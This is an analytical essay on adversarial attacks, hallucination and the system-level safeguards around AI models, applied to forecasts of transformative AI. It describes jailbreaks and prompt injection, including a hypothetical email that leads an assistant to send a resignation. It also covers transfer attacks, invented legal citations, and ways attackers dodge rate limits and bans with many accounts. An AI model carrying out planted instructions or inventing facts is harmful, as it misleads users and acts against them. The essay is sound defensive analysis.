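# System-level mitigations for adversarial vulnerability and hallucination, and what they imply for forecasts of transformative AI

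## Two unsolved weaknesses and the mitigations built around them

Neural networks are programs that learn what to do from examples. They sort images, write text and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. Two of their weaknesses remain unsolved so far. Someone who wants a network to fail can usually construct an input that makes it fail, and networks that write text sometimes state falsehoods as confidently as facts. Companies have still put these systems into wide use, mostly by surrounding the model with safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests, search engines that supply documents, usage limits, and people who check the output. How well these safeguards work matters for forecasts of AI's effects on the economy and science, because people can't leave important work to a system that fails unpredictably.

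The best-known attack on an image classifier involves a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that a network called GoogLeNet labelled correctly and added a faint pattern to it. No pixel moved by more than about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and to a person the picture looks the same. The network now labelled it a gibbon, with high confidence, as OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) recounts. The pattern only looks like random noise. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether a higher or a lower value would increase the network's error, then nudges the pixel a tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

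$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, J the measure of error and η the added pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect by considering a network that multiplies n pixel values by weights of average size m and adds up the results. Changing each pixel by ε can shift the total by εmn. Because an image has so many pixels, this shift can be large even though each change is invisible.

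The other weakness, hallucination, became notorious through a federal lawsuit in New York, which the judge recounts in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023). Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a metal serving cart that struck his knee. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting brief cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court. It came with a docket number, a volume and page, and the names of three real judges. Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up," but the docket number, volume and page belonged to other cases, and the appeals court's clerk confirmed that no such decision existed.

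### What the terms cover

Adversarial vulnerability is a model's tendency to fail on inputs chosen to make it fail. These inputs can be physical objects as well as image files. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that black and white stickers on a real stop sign caused a road-sign classifier to misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

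Attacks on language models usually consist of words. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Some jailbreaks bury the request in a very long prompt. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that others just use strange capitalisation. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain, so it is more useful to an attacker who needs many answers.

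Jailbreaks come from the user, but prompt injections come from a third party, who diverts the model from the user's task by hiding instructions in something it will read. CyberScoop described a hypothetical case in which a user asks an assistant to draft an out-of-office reply. The assistant finds a malicious email in the mailbox, treats its text as an order, and sends a resignation message. Attackers can also hide the text in a web page, where human visitors can't see it. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

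Attacks on language models are harder to measure than attacks on image classifiers. An experimenter testing an image classifier can cap the change to each pixel and count wrong labels. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that any text may serve as an attack on a language model, and that "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. A jailbreak success rate therefore depends on how hard the attackers tried and on who or what judged the answers.

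A model can hallucinate, or present a false or unsupported statement as fact, without any attacker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that a leading open model, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. The paper's explanation has two parts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has little basis for predicting one that appears in its training text only once or never. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong after its first stage of training. Later training could teach it to abstain when it does not know, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune their models to such tests reward guessing.

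Researchers use the word "hallucination" loosely. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited the text-based papers with the word in their titles at five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Many papers also count answers that openly express doubt, which are less dangerous because they warn the reader. The paper also proposes testing whether any rewording of the question brings out the right answer. If one does, the model had the knowledge and misapplied it. If none does, the knowledge is probably missing or out of reach, and the model is likely to need an outside source or retraining.

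When a model can search for documents, a wrong answer may have causes other than hallucination. If an assistant misstates a legal deadline, the search may have failed to find the statute. Or the model may have had the statute but miscounted the days, which is a reasoning error, or asserted a rule that appears nowhere in the text, which is a hallucination. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a method for repairing such systems, similarly distinguishes failed searches from wrong conclusions drawn from sufficient evidence, because each needs a different repair.

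*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) turns part of this into a rule. It attributes a wrong answer to the search if the fetched documents lack the needed information, and to the model if they contain it but the answer departs from them. On 600 simulated wrong answers with a known cause, the rule identified that cause 91% of the time. Real cases will be harder, because a judge model has to score both conditions and makes errors. The categories also overlap. A model may invent an answer after its search finds nothing, and Kalai and colleagues count miscounting a letter in a word as a hallucination, where others would call it a reasoning error.

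### Changing the model or protecting the system

A model-level fix changes the model, usually by training, to make the failure rarer. A system-level mitigation is a measure outside the step in which the model produces its answer, and it prevents, catches or limits the harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, surveyed its members' safeguards in 2025. Some safeguards, such as removing dangerous material from the training data and training a model to refuse, are model-level fixes. Classifiers, logs, human review, identity checks and restrictions on tools are system-level mitigations because they leave the model unchanged. So is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity for signs of trouble.

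The difference matters most when a model is run outside its original service. A fix inside the model still applies there, but a filter is part of the service, so anyone who downloads the model's weights can run them without it. Refusal training changes the model itself, but the Forum's survey notes that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it.

People disagree about how much of the work belongs outside the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that defences against misuse must be mainly outside it. Their example is a phishing email whose text looks like any other business email but links to a malicious page the model never sees. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They grant exceptions for content that is harmful in itself, and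 they think the argument is weaker for prompt injection. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objected to the blanket rule and argued that some interventions do belong in the model. That seems right, but it doesn't refute the phishing example. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts the model lacks, so a claim that a safeguard is good enough means little unless the use is specified.

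### One request through a deployed assistant

Suppose a lawyer asks a well-defended assistant the question from the Avianca suit, whether bankruptcy pauses the two-year time limit on suing an airline. Few products have all the steps described below.

1. Access controls check the account, and a rate limit caps how many requests it can send.
2. An input filter, a classifier that reads the request, blocks it if it looks harmful; when it blocks a harmless one, that is a false refusal.
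3. The model reads the question and calls a search tool, which fetches court decisions for it to use in its answer, a step known as retrieval.
4. Permissions limit what else the model can do, for instance by requiring a person's approval before it sends an email, so that an instruction planted in a document has less to work with.
5. The model drafts an answer with citations, and a checker, which may be a second model or a program that looks up each case, accepts or rejects the draft.
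6. An output filter reads the answer, in some systems while the model is still writing it, and stops it if the content is dangerous.
7. A log keeps the exchange, so that investigators can later find abuse that the filters missed.
8. The lawyer opens the cited decisions and reads them.

The filters, permissions and log mainly protect against attackers. Retrieval, the checker and the human reader mainly protect against hallucination, though retrieval also brings in outside text, which could contain a prompt injection. None of these steps makes the model less likely to invent a case when it works from memory. Human review can also fail. Schwartz looked for the full text of *Varghese*, could not find it, and did not say so. Castel also found that Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the brief, had read it for style and had not looked up any of the cases.

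### How the field arrived here

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs, by amounts a person can hardly see, until a network labelled every one of them "ostrich", and they found that many such images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues tried the obvious model-level fix, which was to include attack images when training a network that reads handwritten digits. Its error rate under their attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the images it still got wrong was 81.4%. Many further defences followed and failed. Often they had only hidden from the attacker which way to change the pixels, and OpenAI explained in 2017 that an attacker could get around this by training a substitute model, building the attack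 on it, and then using that attack on the original. In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini contrasted this with encryption, where researchers had a nearly perfect standard within six years, while defences for neural networks were still being "broken by undergrads". Capability improved quickly over the same period without a matching gain in robustness, as image generators went from crude pictures to a corgi in sunglasses riding a bicycle through Times Square.

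Attention then moved to language models, although the older problem was still open. Rando and colleagues judged in 2025 that even resistance to tiny changes in an image remained largely unsolved, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) was still addressing the theory. In practice, developers added mitigations outside the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, reports that developers originally adopted retrieval to reduce hallucination, and that hallucination persists despite it. To defend against attackers, developers supplemented refusal training with input filters, output filters and monitors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such layers as increasingly common and notes that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

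### Three meanings of "closed"

Someone who calls one of these weaknesses closed may mean that the model itself no longer fails that way, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. Nobody has achieved this for either weakness. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production, and Kalai and colleagues found hallucinations in that year's latest models.

They may mean something weaker, that the weakness is contained: it remains in the model, but the harm in a stated use stays below a stated tolerable level. An assistant that looks up every citation before it displays an answer might contain the problem of invented cases in legal research, but the lookup gives no protection on questions that no database covers. The tolerable level also varies by use, since an error rate that is acceptable for a first draft of an advertisement would be reckless for drug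 doses. A claim of containment against attackers also needs a date and some description of the attackers, because people who probe a filter learn from it.

Or they may mean that the weakness is contained in every use that a particular forecast depends on. This is the meaning that matters for forecasts of transformative AI, which would change the economy or the pace of research on the scale of the industrial revolution. Such a forecast assumes that AI systems will do certain kinds of work, such as running long research projects or handling a company's accounts and correspondence. It does not require a model free of either weakness, but success in customer service or legal search is not enough to support it unless the forecast depends on those uses.

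The forecaster therefore has to ask whether measures outside the model can keep the harm from each weakness tolerable in every use the forecast assumes, and whether those uses would still be worthwhile given the expense, delay and false refusals the measures add. Many of those uses do not exist yet, so the answer also depends on how well containment in today's uses predicts containment in future ones.

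## How the models perform without mitigations

A forecaster needs to know how often the models fail on their own, and whether newer ones fail less often, before asking how much a filter or a search engine helps.

### Image classifiers under attack

The usual test for images uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8. A classifier earns credit for a picture only if no permitted change makes it give a wrong label. Its robust accuracy is the share of the N test pictures on which it earns credit:

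$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \tfrac{8}{255}\right]$$

Here f is the classifier, x is an image with pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1, y is the correct label, and δ is the attacker's change to the image. The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

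Because nobody can try every permitted change, testers run strong attacks and count the pictures that the classifier still gets right. The published figure is therefore an upper limit that a better attack could lower. RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, runs a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack and also records any lower figure that other attacks produce. One network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack alone, but 64.20% when testers also tried attack images made for the older network it was based on.

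An ordinary network on the leaderboard correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures and 0% of attacked ones. The best defended network correctly labels 73.71% of pictures under attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) presents this network and describes the problem as simple, long-studied and still unsolved. Its training method builds on the one Goodfellow and colleagues tried in 2014, which trains networks on attacked images, and adds 300 million synthetic pictures.

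Most of the progress came early. The best-known defence of 2018 scores 44.04%, and by October 2020 the leading network had reached 65.87%. Over the next four years the top score rose by only about eight points, to 74%, and the leaderboard has no entries from 2025 or 2026. Neglect may explain some of this slowdown, since Rando and colleagues describe a field that has moved on to language models. The slowdown therefore doesn't prove that 74% is close to a ceiling.

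Networks do worse on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, where the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench is 42.66%. Defended networks also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that papers on robustness rarely report this loss of accuracy in full. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% on unaltered pictures, while the best undefended network reaches 99.5%, so the defended networks make about thirteen times as many errors. The comparison is a little unfair because the two groups use different network designs. When Bunzel matched each of the leaderboard's defended networks with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the average gap shrank from 12.0 percentage points to 7.6. A company that is seldom attacked could still reasonably decide that the training isn't worth it.

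### Why progress on language models is harder to judge

An attacker working on an image can calculate which way to change every pixel. Automated attacks on images outperformed people and reliably found the worst cases. The same calculation gives much less guidance for text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that people were still finding better jailbreaks than programs were. If so, a language model may pass an automated test merely because the attack was weak.

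Researchers can sometimes prove that no change to an image below a given size will make an attack succeed. Rando and colleagues see little hope of such proofs for language models without a formal definition of an attack or of harm. Developers mostly train against attacks they already know. Outsiders struggle to check the results because companies patch their models without announcing it, so a jailbreak that works one month may fail the next without outsiders knowing why. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work could pass without meaningful progress.

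Part of this assessment may be out of date. Developers now use language models as attackers, and these models can invent the kinds of role-plays and cover stories that once required a person. OpenAI uses one called GPT-Red to train and test its models.

### Jailbreaks and planted instructions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes two kinds of jailbreak test, which OpenAI ran without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the public service.

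The static test is a fixed list of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and the score is the share of attacks that the model refuses. GPT-Red and other attacker models were instructed to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models, which makes comparisons with those models less informative. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra could not do well on those just because it had trained against the attacker that wrote them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreak requests, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

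In the multi-turn test, the attacker reads the model's answers and changes its approach. OpenAI scores this test by the worst case, so if the attacker has ten attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite unlike those it had trained with. But *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong post commenting on the card, describes the worst-case rate as "far from 100%" and concludes that anyone determined to jailbreak the model will succeed. The post treats outside monitoring as the real defence.

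The biggest improvement is in resisting prompt injection through emails, web pages and other outside material. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. The lower figure is GPT-5.6 Sol's, since TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives that model's failure rate as 3.77%. Astra's failure rate was 0.21%, about an eighteenth of that. OpenAI does not say whether safeguards were also off in this test, so they may account for some of the gain.

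These percentages are averages per query, and an attacker is rarely limited to one query. If every attempt had the same independent 0.21% chance, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.0021)^n$$

which is 19% for a hundred attempts and 88% for a thousand. Sol's failure rate would give the attacker a 98% chance within the first hundred, so the improvement is real, but it mostly buys time.

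Attempts are not really independent, however, and the average doesn't show this either. A failure rate of 0.21% could mean that every attack has a small chance of working, or that two attacks in a thousand work every time and the rest never do. In the second case, most attackers would fail until somebody found one of the working attacks and shared it. The average also depends on who wrote the attacks. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train Astra against injections and then measured the result with GPT-Red's attacks. An outside set of attacks from the security company Gray Swan, scored over 15 attempts, succeeded far more often.

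### Knowing less or guessing more

A developer can make a model hallucinate less by teaching it more facts or by teaching it to stop guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark that separates the two. It asks factual questions about law, health, business, software and other fields, and models answer from what they absorbed in training. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The hallucination rate looks only at the rest:

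$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}$$

A rate of 70% therefore means that a model gives a wrong answer in 70% of the cases where it fails to give the right one, not that 70% of all its answers are false. In the other 30% of those cases, it declines to answer or gives a partial answer.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is a good example. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the benchmark, it had the highest accuracy in November 2026, at 68%. Its net score, which is the share right minus the share wrong, was 46. So it got 22% of the questions wrong, which leaves 10% that it declined or answered in part. Those 22 wrong answers out of 32 failures make a hallucination rate of about 70%. The same arithmetic works for two of Google's models:

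| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 70% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | about 46 |

(Rounding makes one row add up to 101%.)

Fable 5.1 and Argon have almost the same net score, but out of a hundred questions, Fable gives about twenty more right answers than Argon and about twenty more wrong ones. These cancel out because the net score weights right and wrong answers equally, which suits few real uses. Someone collecting ideas to check later would probably prefer Fable. A lawyer in Schwartz's position would be better off with Argon, because one invented case would do more damage than several blanks.

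Even this does not quite test the model on its own. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June, the service passed 9% of the questions to a different model, Opus 4.8.

Accuracy and guessing have also changed separately over time. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the benchmark, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put its hallucination rate at 88%, the same as its predecessor's. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the new model made 35% fewer errors than its predecessor on FACTS Parametric, another test of recall. The model recalled more facts but was no more likely to abstain when it didn't know the answer. Less than a year later, Argon's hallucination rate was 4%.

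Other companies' models show the same uneven movement. In an earlier 2026 version of the results, Artificial Analysis listed 57% as the highest accuracy and 17% as the lowest hallucination rate, compared with 68% and 4% now. The October update removed questions that had become too easy, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Removing them should make the gain in accuracy look smaller than it was. It should affect the hallucination rate less, because that rate ignores questions a model gets right, and it could hardly explain a fall from 88% to 4%.

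Developers have made different choices. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the benchmark than Opus 4.8, but it also answered more often when unsure, and its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. One possible reason is that tests reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues point out.

OpenAI measures hallucination differently, by replaying ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a test built from older models' mistakes favours a newer model, as the static jailbreak list does.

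The rate at which models invent software packages has improved less, if at all. Programmers build on packages that other people have published, and a model writing code sometimes calls for one that doesn't exist. An attacker can then publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. In a 2024 study, the best model had a rate of 3.59%. A 2026 study found rates from 3.63% to 5.02%. The studies may differ in ways that affect the comparison, but they show no obvious drop after two years of better models. Learning to decline obscure factual questions may not help a model in the middle of a program, where it has to write something on the next line.

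### Easy questions, asked more than once

A model can also be wrong about something it usually gets right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, written by starting from ones that some model had already missed. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right every time, across repeated tries and close variants.

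The starting point makes these questions harder for models than everyday ones, so the 14% failure rate does not carry over to ordinary use. The gap between the two scores is more informative, because a single-try score credits a model with questions it would miss on another day or in another wording. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. The best models still misread pictures that people find easy, even when no attacker is involved.

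### Which weakness is yielding

Training is reducing hallucination, at least where a developer accepts more unanswered questions. Adversarial vulnerability has stayed about the same for images. For language models, average vulnerability is falling quickly, but this matters less than an equal fall in hallucination because attackers adapt to a new model, while a question about an obscure court case doesn't get harder when the model learns to say "I don't know". Astra's 0.21% comes from OpenAI's own automated attacker, so it cannot show what people will find after months of studying the model.

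## When unreliable parts can make a reliable system

A system built around a model that fails one time in ten can fail as rarely as one time in a thousand, or it may fail almost as often as the model, depending on how the failures of its parts combine. The numbers in the worked examples are hypothetical.

### Voting and shared errors

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, treated error as "an essential part of the process under consideration". His lectures, published in 1956, dealt with circuits whose components each fail some fixed share of the time. One of his basic devices takes three copies of a signal and passes on the majority value. If each copy is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when two or three copies are wrong:

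$$3\epsilon^2(1-\epsilon)+\epsilon^3 = 3\epsilon^2-2\epsilon^3$$

If three copies make errors independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If each is wrong 1% of the time, the majority vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

The device that counts the votes can fail too. If it outputs the wrong value 1% of the time, nothing that depends on a single vote can be more than 99% reliable. But in a long chain of such votes, each fed by three independent copies, the error rate settles at about 1.03% however long the chain is, because each vote removes nearly all the errors that reached it. The scheme breaks down if the voting devices fail more than one time in six, since errors then build up until the signal is lost. Von Neumann avoided relying on a single vote by carrying each signal on a bundle of wires. In *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and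 the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, Leverentz and Thomas (2018) summarise the result, which is that enough redundancy can drive the chance of error towards zero. The correction has to continue throughout the computation because, as Gács (1986) points out, information stored at any stage decays unless something actively maintains it.

All of this assumes that the copies fail independently. Software engineers made the same assumption when they proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, the chance that all N fail together is roughly the Nth power of the chance that one does.

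Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million.

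Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet on some inputs, eight versions failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, the chance of seeing even one such input in the million tests would have been only about one in 5,000, even assuming that each program failed 1% of the time, which is worse than any of them did. This seems to have happened because some parts of the problem were hard for everybody. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

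Correlated errors, which components tend to make on the same cases, can remove most of the benefit of voting. Suppose that three models each get 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of the questions. But suppose the 10% is an average over easy questions, which make up 80% of the set and which each model misses 1% of the time, and hard ones, which each model misses 46% of the time. Voting nearly eliminates the errors on easy questions but still gets 44% of the hard ones wrong, which makes 8.8% overall. All three models agree on a wrong answer for 1.9% of the questions, about twenty times as often as they would if their errors were independent. This can happen even if the models share no code or training data, as long as they find the same questions hard.

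It is also difficult to show that a particular set of components is free of the problem. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can establish that versions of life-critical software fail independently at the reliability it needs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, have little doubt that diverse components generally outperform a single one, but they write that it is difficult to show that diversity helps in a given case and to estimate by how much.

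Writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one. Language models have made programs cheap, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again. If one model writes every version, its habits are an obvious source of shared mistakes. Some methods for detecting hallucination have a similar weakness. They put the same question to a model several times and flag answers that vary, but a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) notes that consistent errors can escape this kind of detection.

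### Mistakes over many steps

Many of the tasks that matter to a forecaster are long. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability s independently of the rest, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result, then

$$P(\text{success}) = s^n$$

If each step of a task has a 99% chance of being correct, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. If a check after each step finds and repairs 90% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the task succeeds 90% of the time. With the check, a task can be about ten times as long, or 1,000 steps, before its success rate falls to 37%.

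The same check would be much less useful at the end of the task. Suppose a perfect final inspection detects a spoiled result but can't locate the mistake, so the whole task has to start again. A task of 100 steps then needs 2.7 tries on average, which may be acceptable, but a task of 1,000 steps needs about 23,000.

Checks can also introduce errors. If the step-by-step check replaces one correct step in a thousand with a wrong one, success over 100 steps drops from 90% to 82%.

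The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. A model with the same 1% average error could make all its mistakes on one task in a hundred and complete the other 99 perfectly. Later steps can also expose an earlier mistake, as when a program fails to run. But an agent that misreads its instructions may carry out every later step competently and still produce something useless. A forecaster therefore can't predict how a model will do on long tasks from its average error rate per step.

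### What an imperfect checker adds

Suppose the model is right with probability p, and a checker, such as a second model, a test suite or a person, accepts right outputs with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Accepting a wrong output is a false acceptance. Out of all outputs, a share pa is right and accepted, and a share (1−p)b is wrong and accepted, so

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

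Take a checker that accepts 95% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones. For a hundred tasks at each of three levels of difficulty, it gives these results:

| Model right before checking | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Rejected | Accepted outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5 | 1 | 13.5 | 98.8% |
| 50% | 47.5 | 5 | 47.5 | 90.5% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 9 | 81.5 | 51% |

Checking cuts the error rate among accepted answers from 10% to 1.2% on the easy tasks and from 90% to 49% on the hard ones. The drop in percentage points is larger on the hard tasks, but few people could use answers that are wrong about half the time. The checker multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by a/b, which is 9.5 here, but those odds start very low when the model is usually wrong.

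Retrying until the checker accepts an answer doesn't help with this. On the hard tasks, it takes about five attempts, and the accepted answer is still wrong 49% of the time. For 99% of accepted answers to be right when the model is right on only 10% of attempts, the checker would have to accept only about one in a thousand wrong answers.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the checker accepts the same share b of wrong outputs on easy and hard tasks, and wrong answers to hard questions are probably harder to recognise. If the checker accepts 30% of wrong outputs on the hard tasks, only 26% of accepted answers are right.

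If a second checker were as good as the first and its errors were independent of the first one's, answers that passed both would be right 91% of the time on the hard tasks, instead of 51%. If it made exactly the same errors, it would add nothing. This is a reason to prefer checkers that work differently from the model. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest passing a generated program to an external verifier, which tries to prove that the program is correct. When a proof fails, the verifier can sometimes produce a counterexample for the model to use in its next attempt. The verifier's b is close to zero for the property it proves, but it needs a precise statement of what the program should do, and most work doesn't come with one.

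They describe the same trade-off in cars. Automatic emergency braking can rely on a simple radar and a few well-understood control laws, so engineers can give strong assurance that it works in a narrow range of conditions. But it may brake harshly for a cardboard box that the car could have driven over, and it does nothing about hazards outside those conditions.

### An attacker who tries again

Repeated attempts favour the attacker, as they did with Astra's 0.21% failure rate on prompt injections. By the same formula, an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. A rate limit that holds the attacker to 50 attempts therefore greatly reduces the chance of a successful attack without making the model more robust, provided the limit doesn't reset the next day.

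Bans have a similar effect. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, and each failed attempt has a probability c of getting the account closed. The attacker reaches a further attempt only if all the earlier ones failed without a ban, and adding up the chances of success on each attempt gives

$$P(\text{success per account})=\frac{q}{1-(1-q)(1-c)}$$

With q at 0.1% and c at 5%, this is just under 2%. The account lasts about 20 attempts on average, so an attacker who would have had a 63% chance of succeeding over 1,000 attempts usually loses the account long before making that many.

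An attacker can undo this protection by opening new accounts. With 35 accounts the attacker's chance is back to 50%, and with 50 it is 63%, the same as for 1,000 attempts without bans. How much the bans help therefore depends on how hard accounts are to get. If an account needs only a new email address, the bans are just a nuisance, but if it needs a verified identity, few people could obtain 50, and those who tried would leave a trail. Bans also protect better if the company can recognise that several accounts belong to one person.

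These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but attackers learn from earlier attempts. An attacker who practises elsewhere first may succeed on 1% of attempts, which raises the chance of success per account from 2% to 17%. The company can't act on the failed practice attempts because they don't appear in its logs.

Some honest users would also lose their accounts. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, and each block carries the same 5% risk of a ban, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has about a 5% chance of being banned. A company could have a person review each case before closing an account, but that takes time and money.

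### Refusing and repairing

Adversarial vulnerability and hallucination need different defences because an attacker is a person with aims and limited resources. An attacker adapts, so a checker's false acceptance rate on ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to how often it will accept inputs that somebody has selected because they get through. But the company can also slow an attacker down, identify them, and make the attempt too expensive or too risky to be worthwhile.

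Hallucinations occur when honest people use the system as intended, so there is no attacker to deter, and limiting users' requests cuts useful answers along with false ones. But hallucinations don't adapt to get past a checker, as attackers do. If the questions stay much the same, one month's error rate is a reasonable guide to the next month's. A company can therefore learn about hallucination from experience more safely than it can learn about attacks, although its old measurements may not hold for a new kind of task.

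A filter that blocks a request for help with a chemical weapon has succeeded, and nothing of value is lost, but when a checker blocks a false answer, the user still needs a true one. In the hard-task example, the checker rejected 81.5% of outputs, and a person or a system has to redo that work.

Knight and Leveson describe an older system in which stopping was good enough. Swedish State Railways controlled signals around Gothenburg with two programs. If their results differed, the lights turned red, and the trains stopped safely but ran late. It is similarly acceptable for an aircraft's flap control to disconnect itself, because the aircraft can continue and land with backup procedures. A legal brief or a research project rarely has such an acceptable way to stop. An assistant that stops at every doubtful step does no harm, but that kind of safety doesn't support a forecast that assumes the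 assistant will finish the research.

Filters that block attacks also block some harmless requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests while wrongly blocking 0.1% of harmless ones. For every harmful request it stops, it turns away about ten or eleven harmless ones. That may be acceptable if the filter is preventing help with a weapon, but not if it is preventing a rude poem.

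Prompt injection has some of the disadvantages of both weaknesses. The attacker adapts, and blocking the poisoned email or web page may leave the user's task undone. Account bans do least against this attack because the account belongs to the victim. It is also the attack that matters most for forecasts about agents that handle correspondence or do research online.

### What the proofs about filters rule out

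Several papers prove that filters must fail, but each proof depends on its assumptions about what the filter has to do and what the attacker or the model can do.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science. The theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is permitted. A filter that has to recognise all malicious code faces this problem. The theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it does not strictly apply to real computers.

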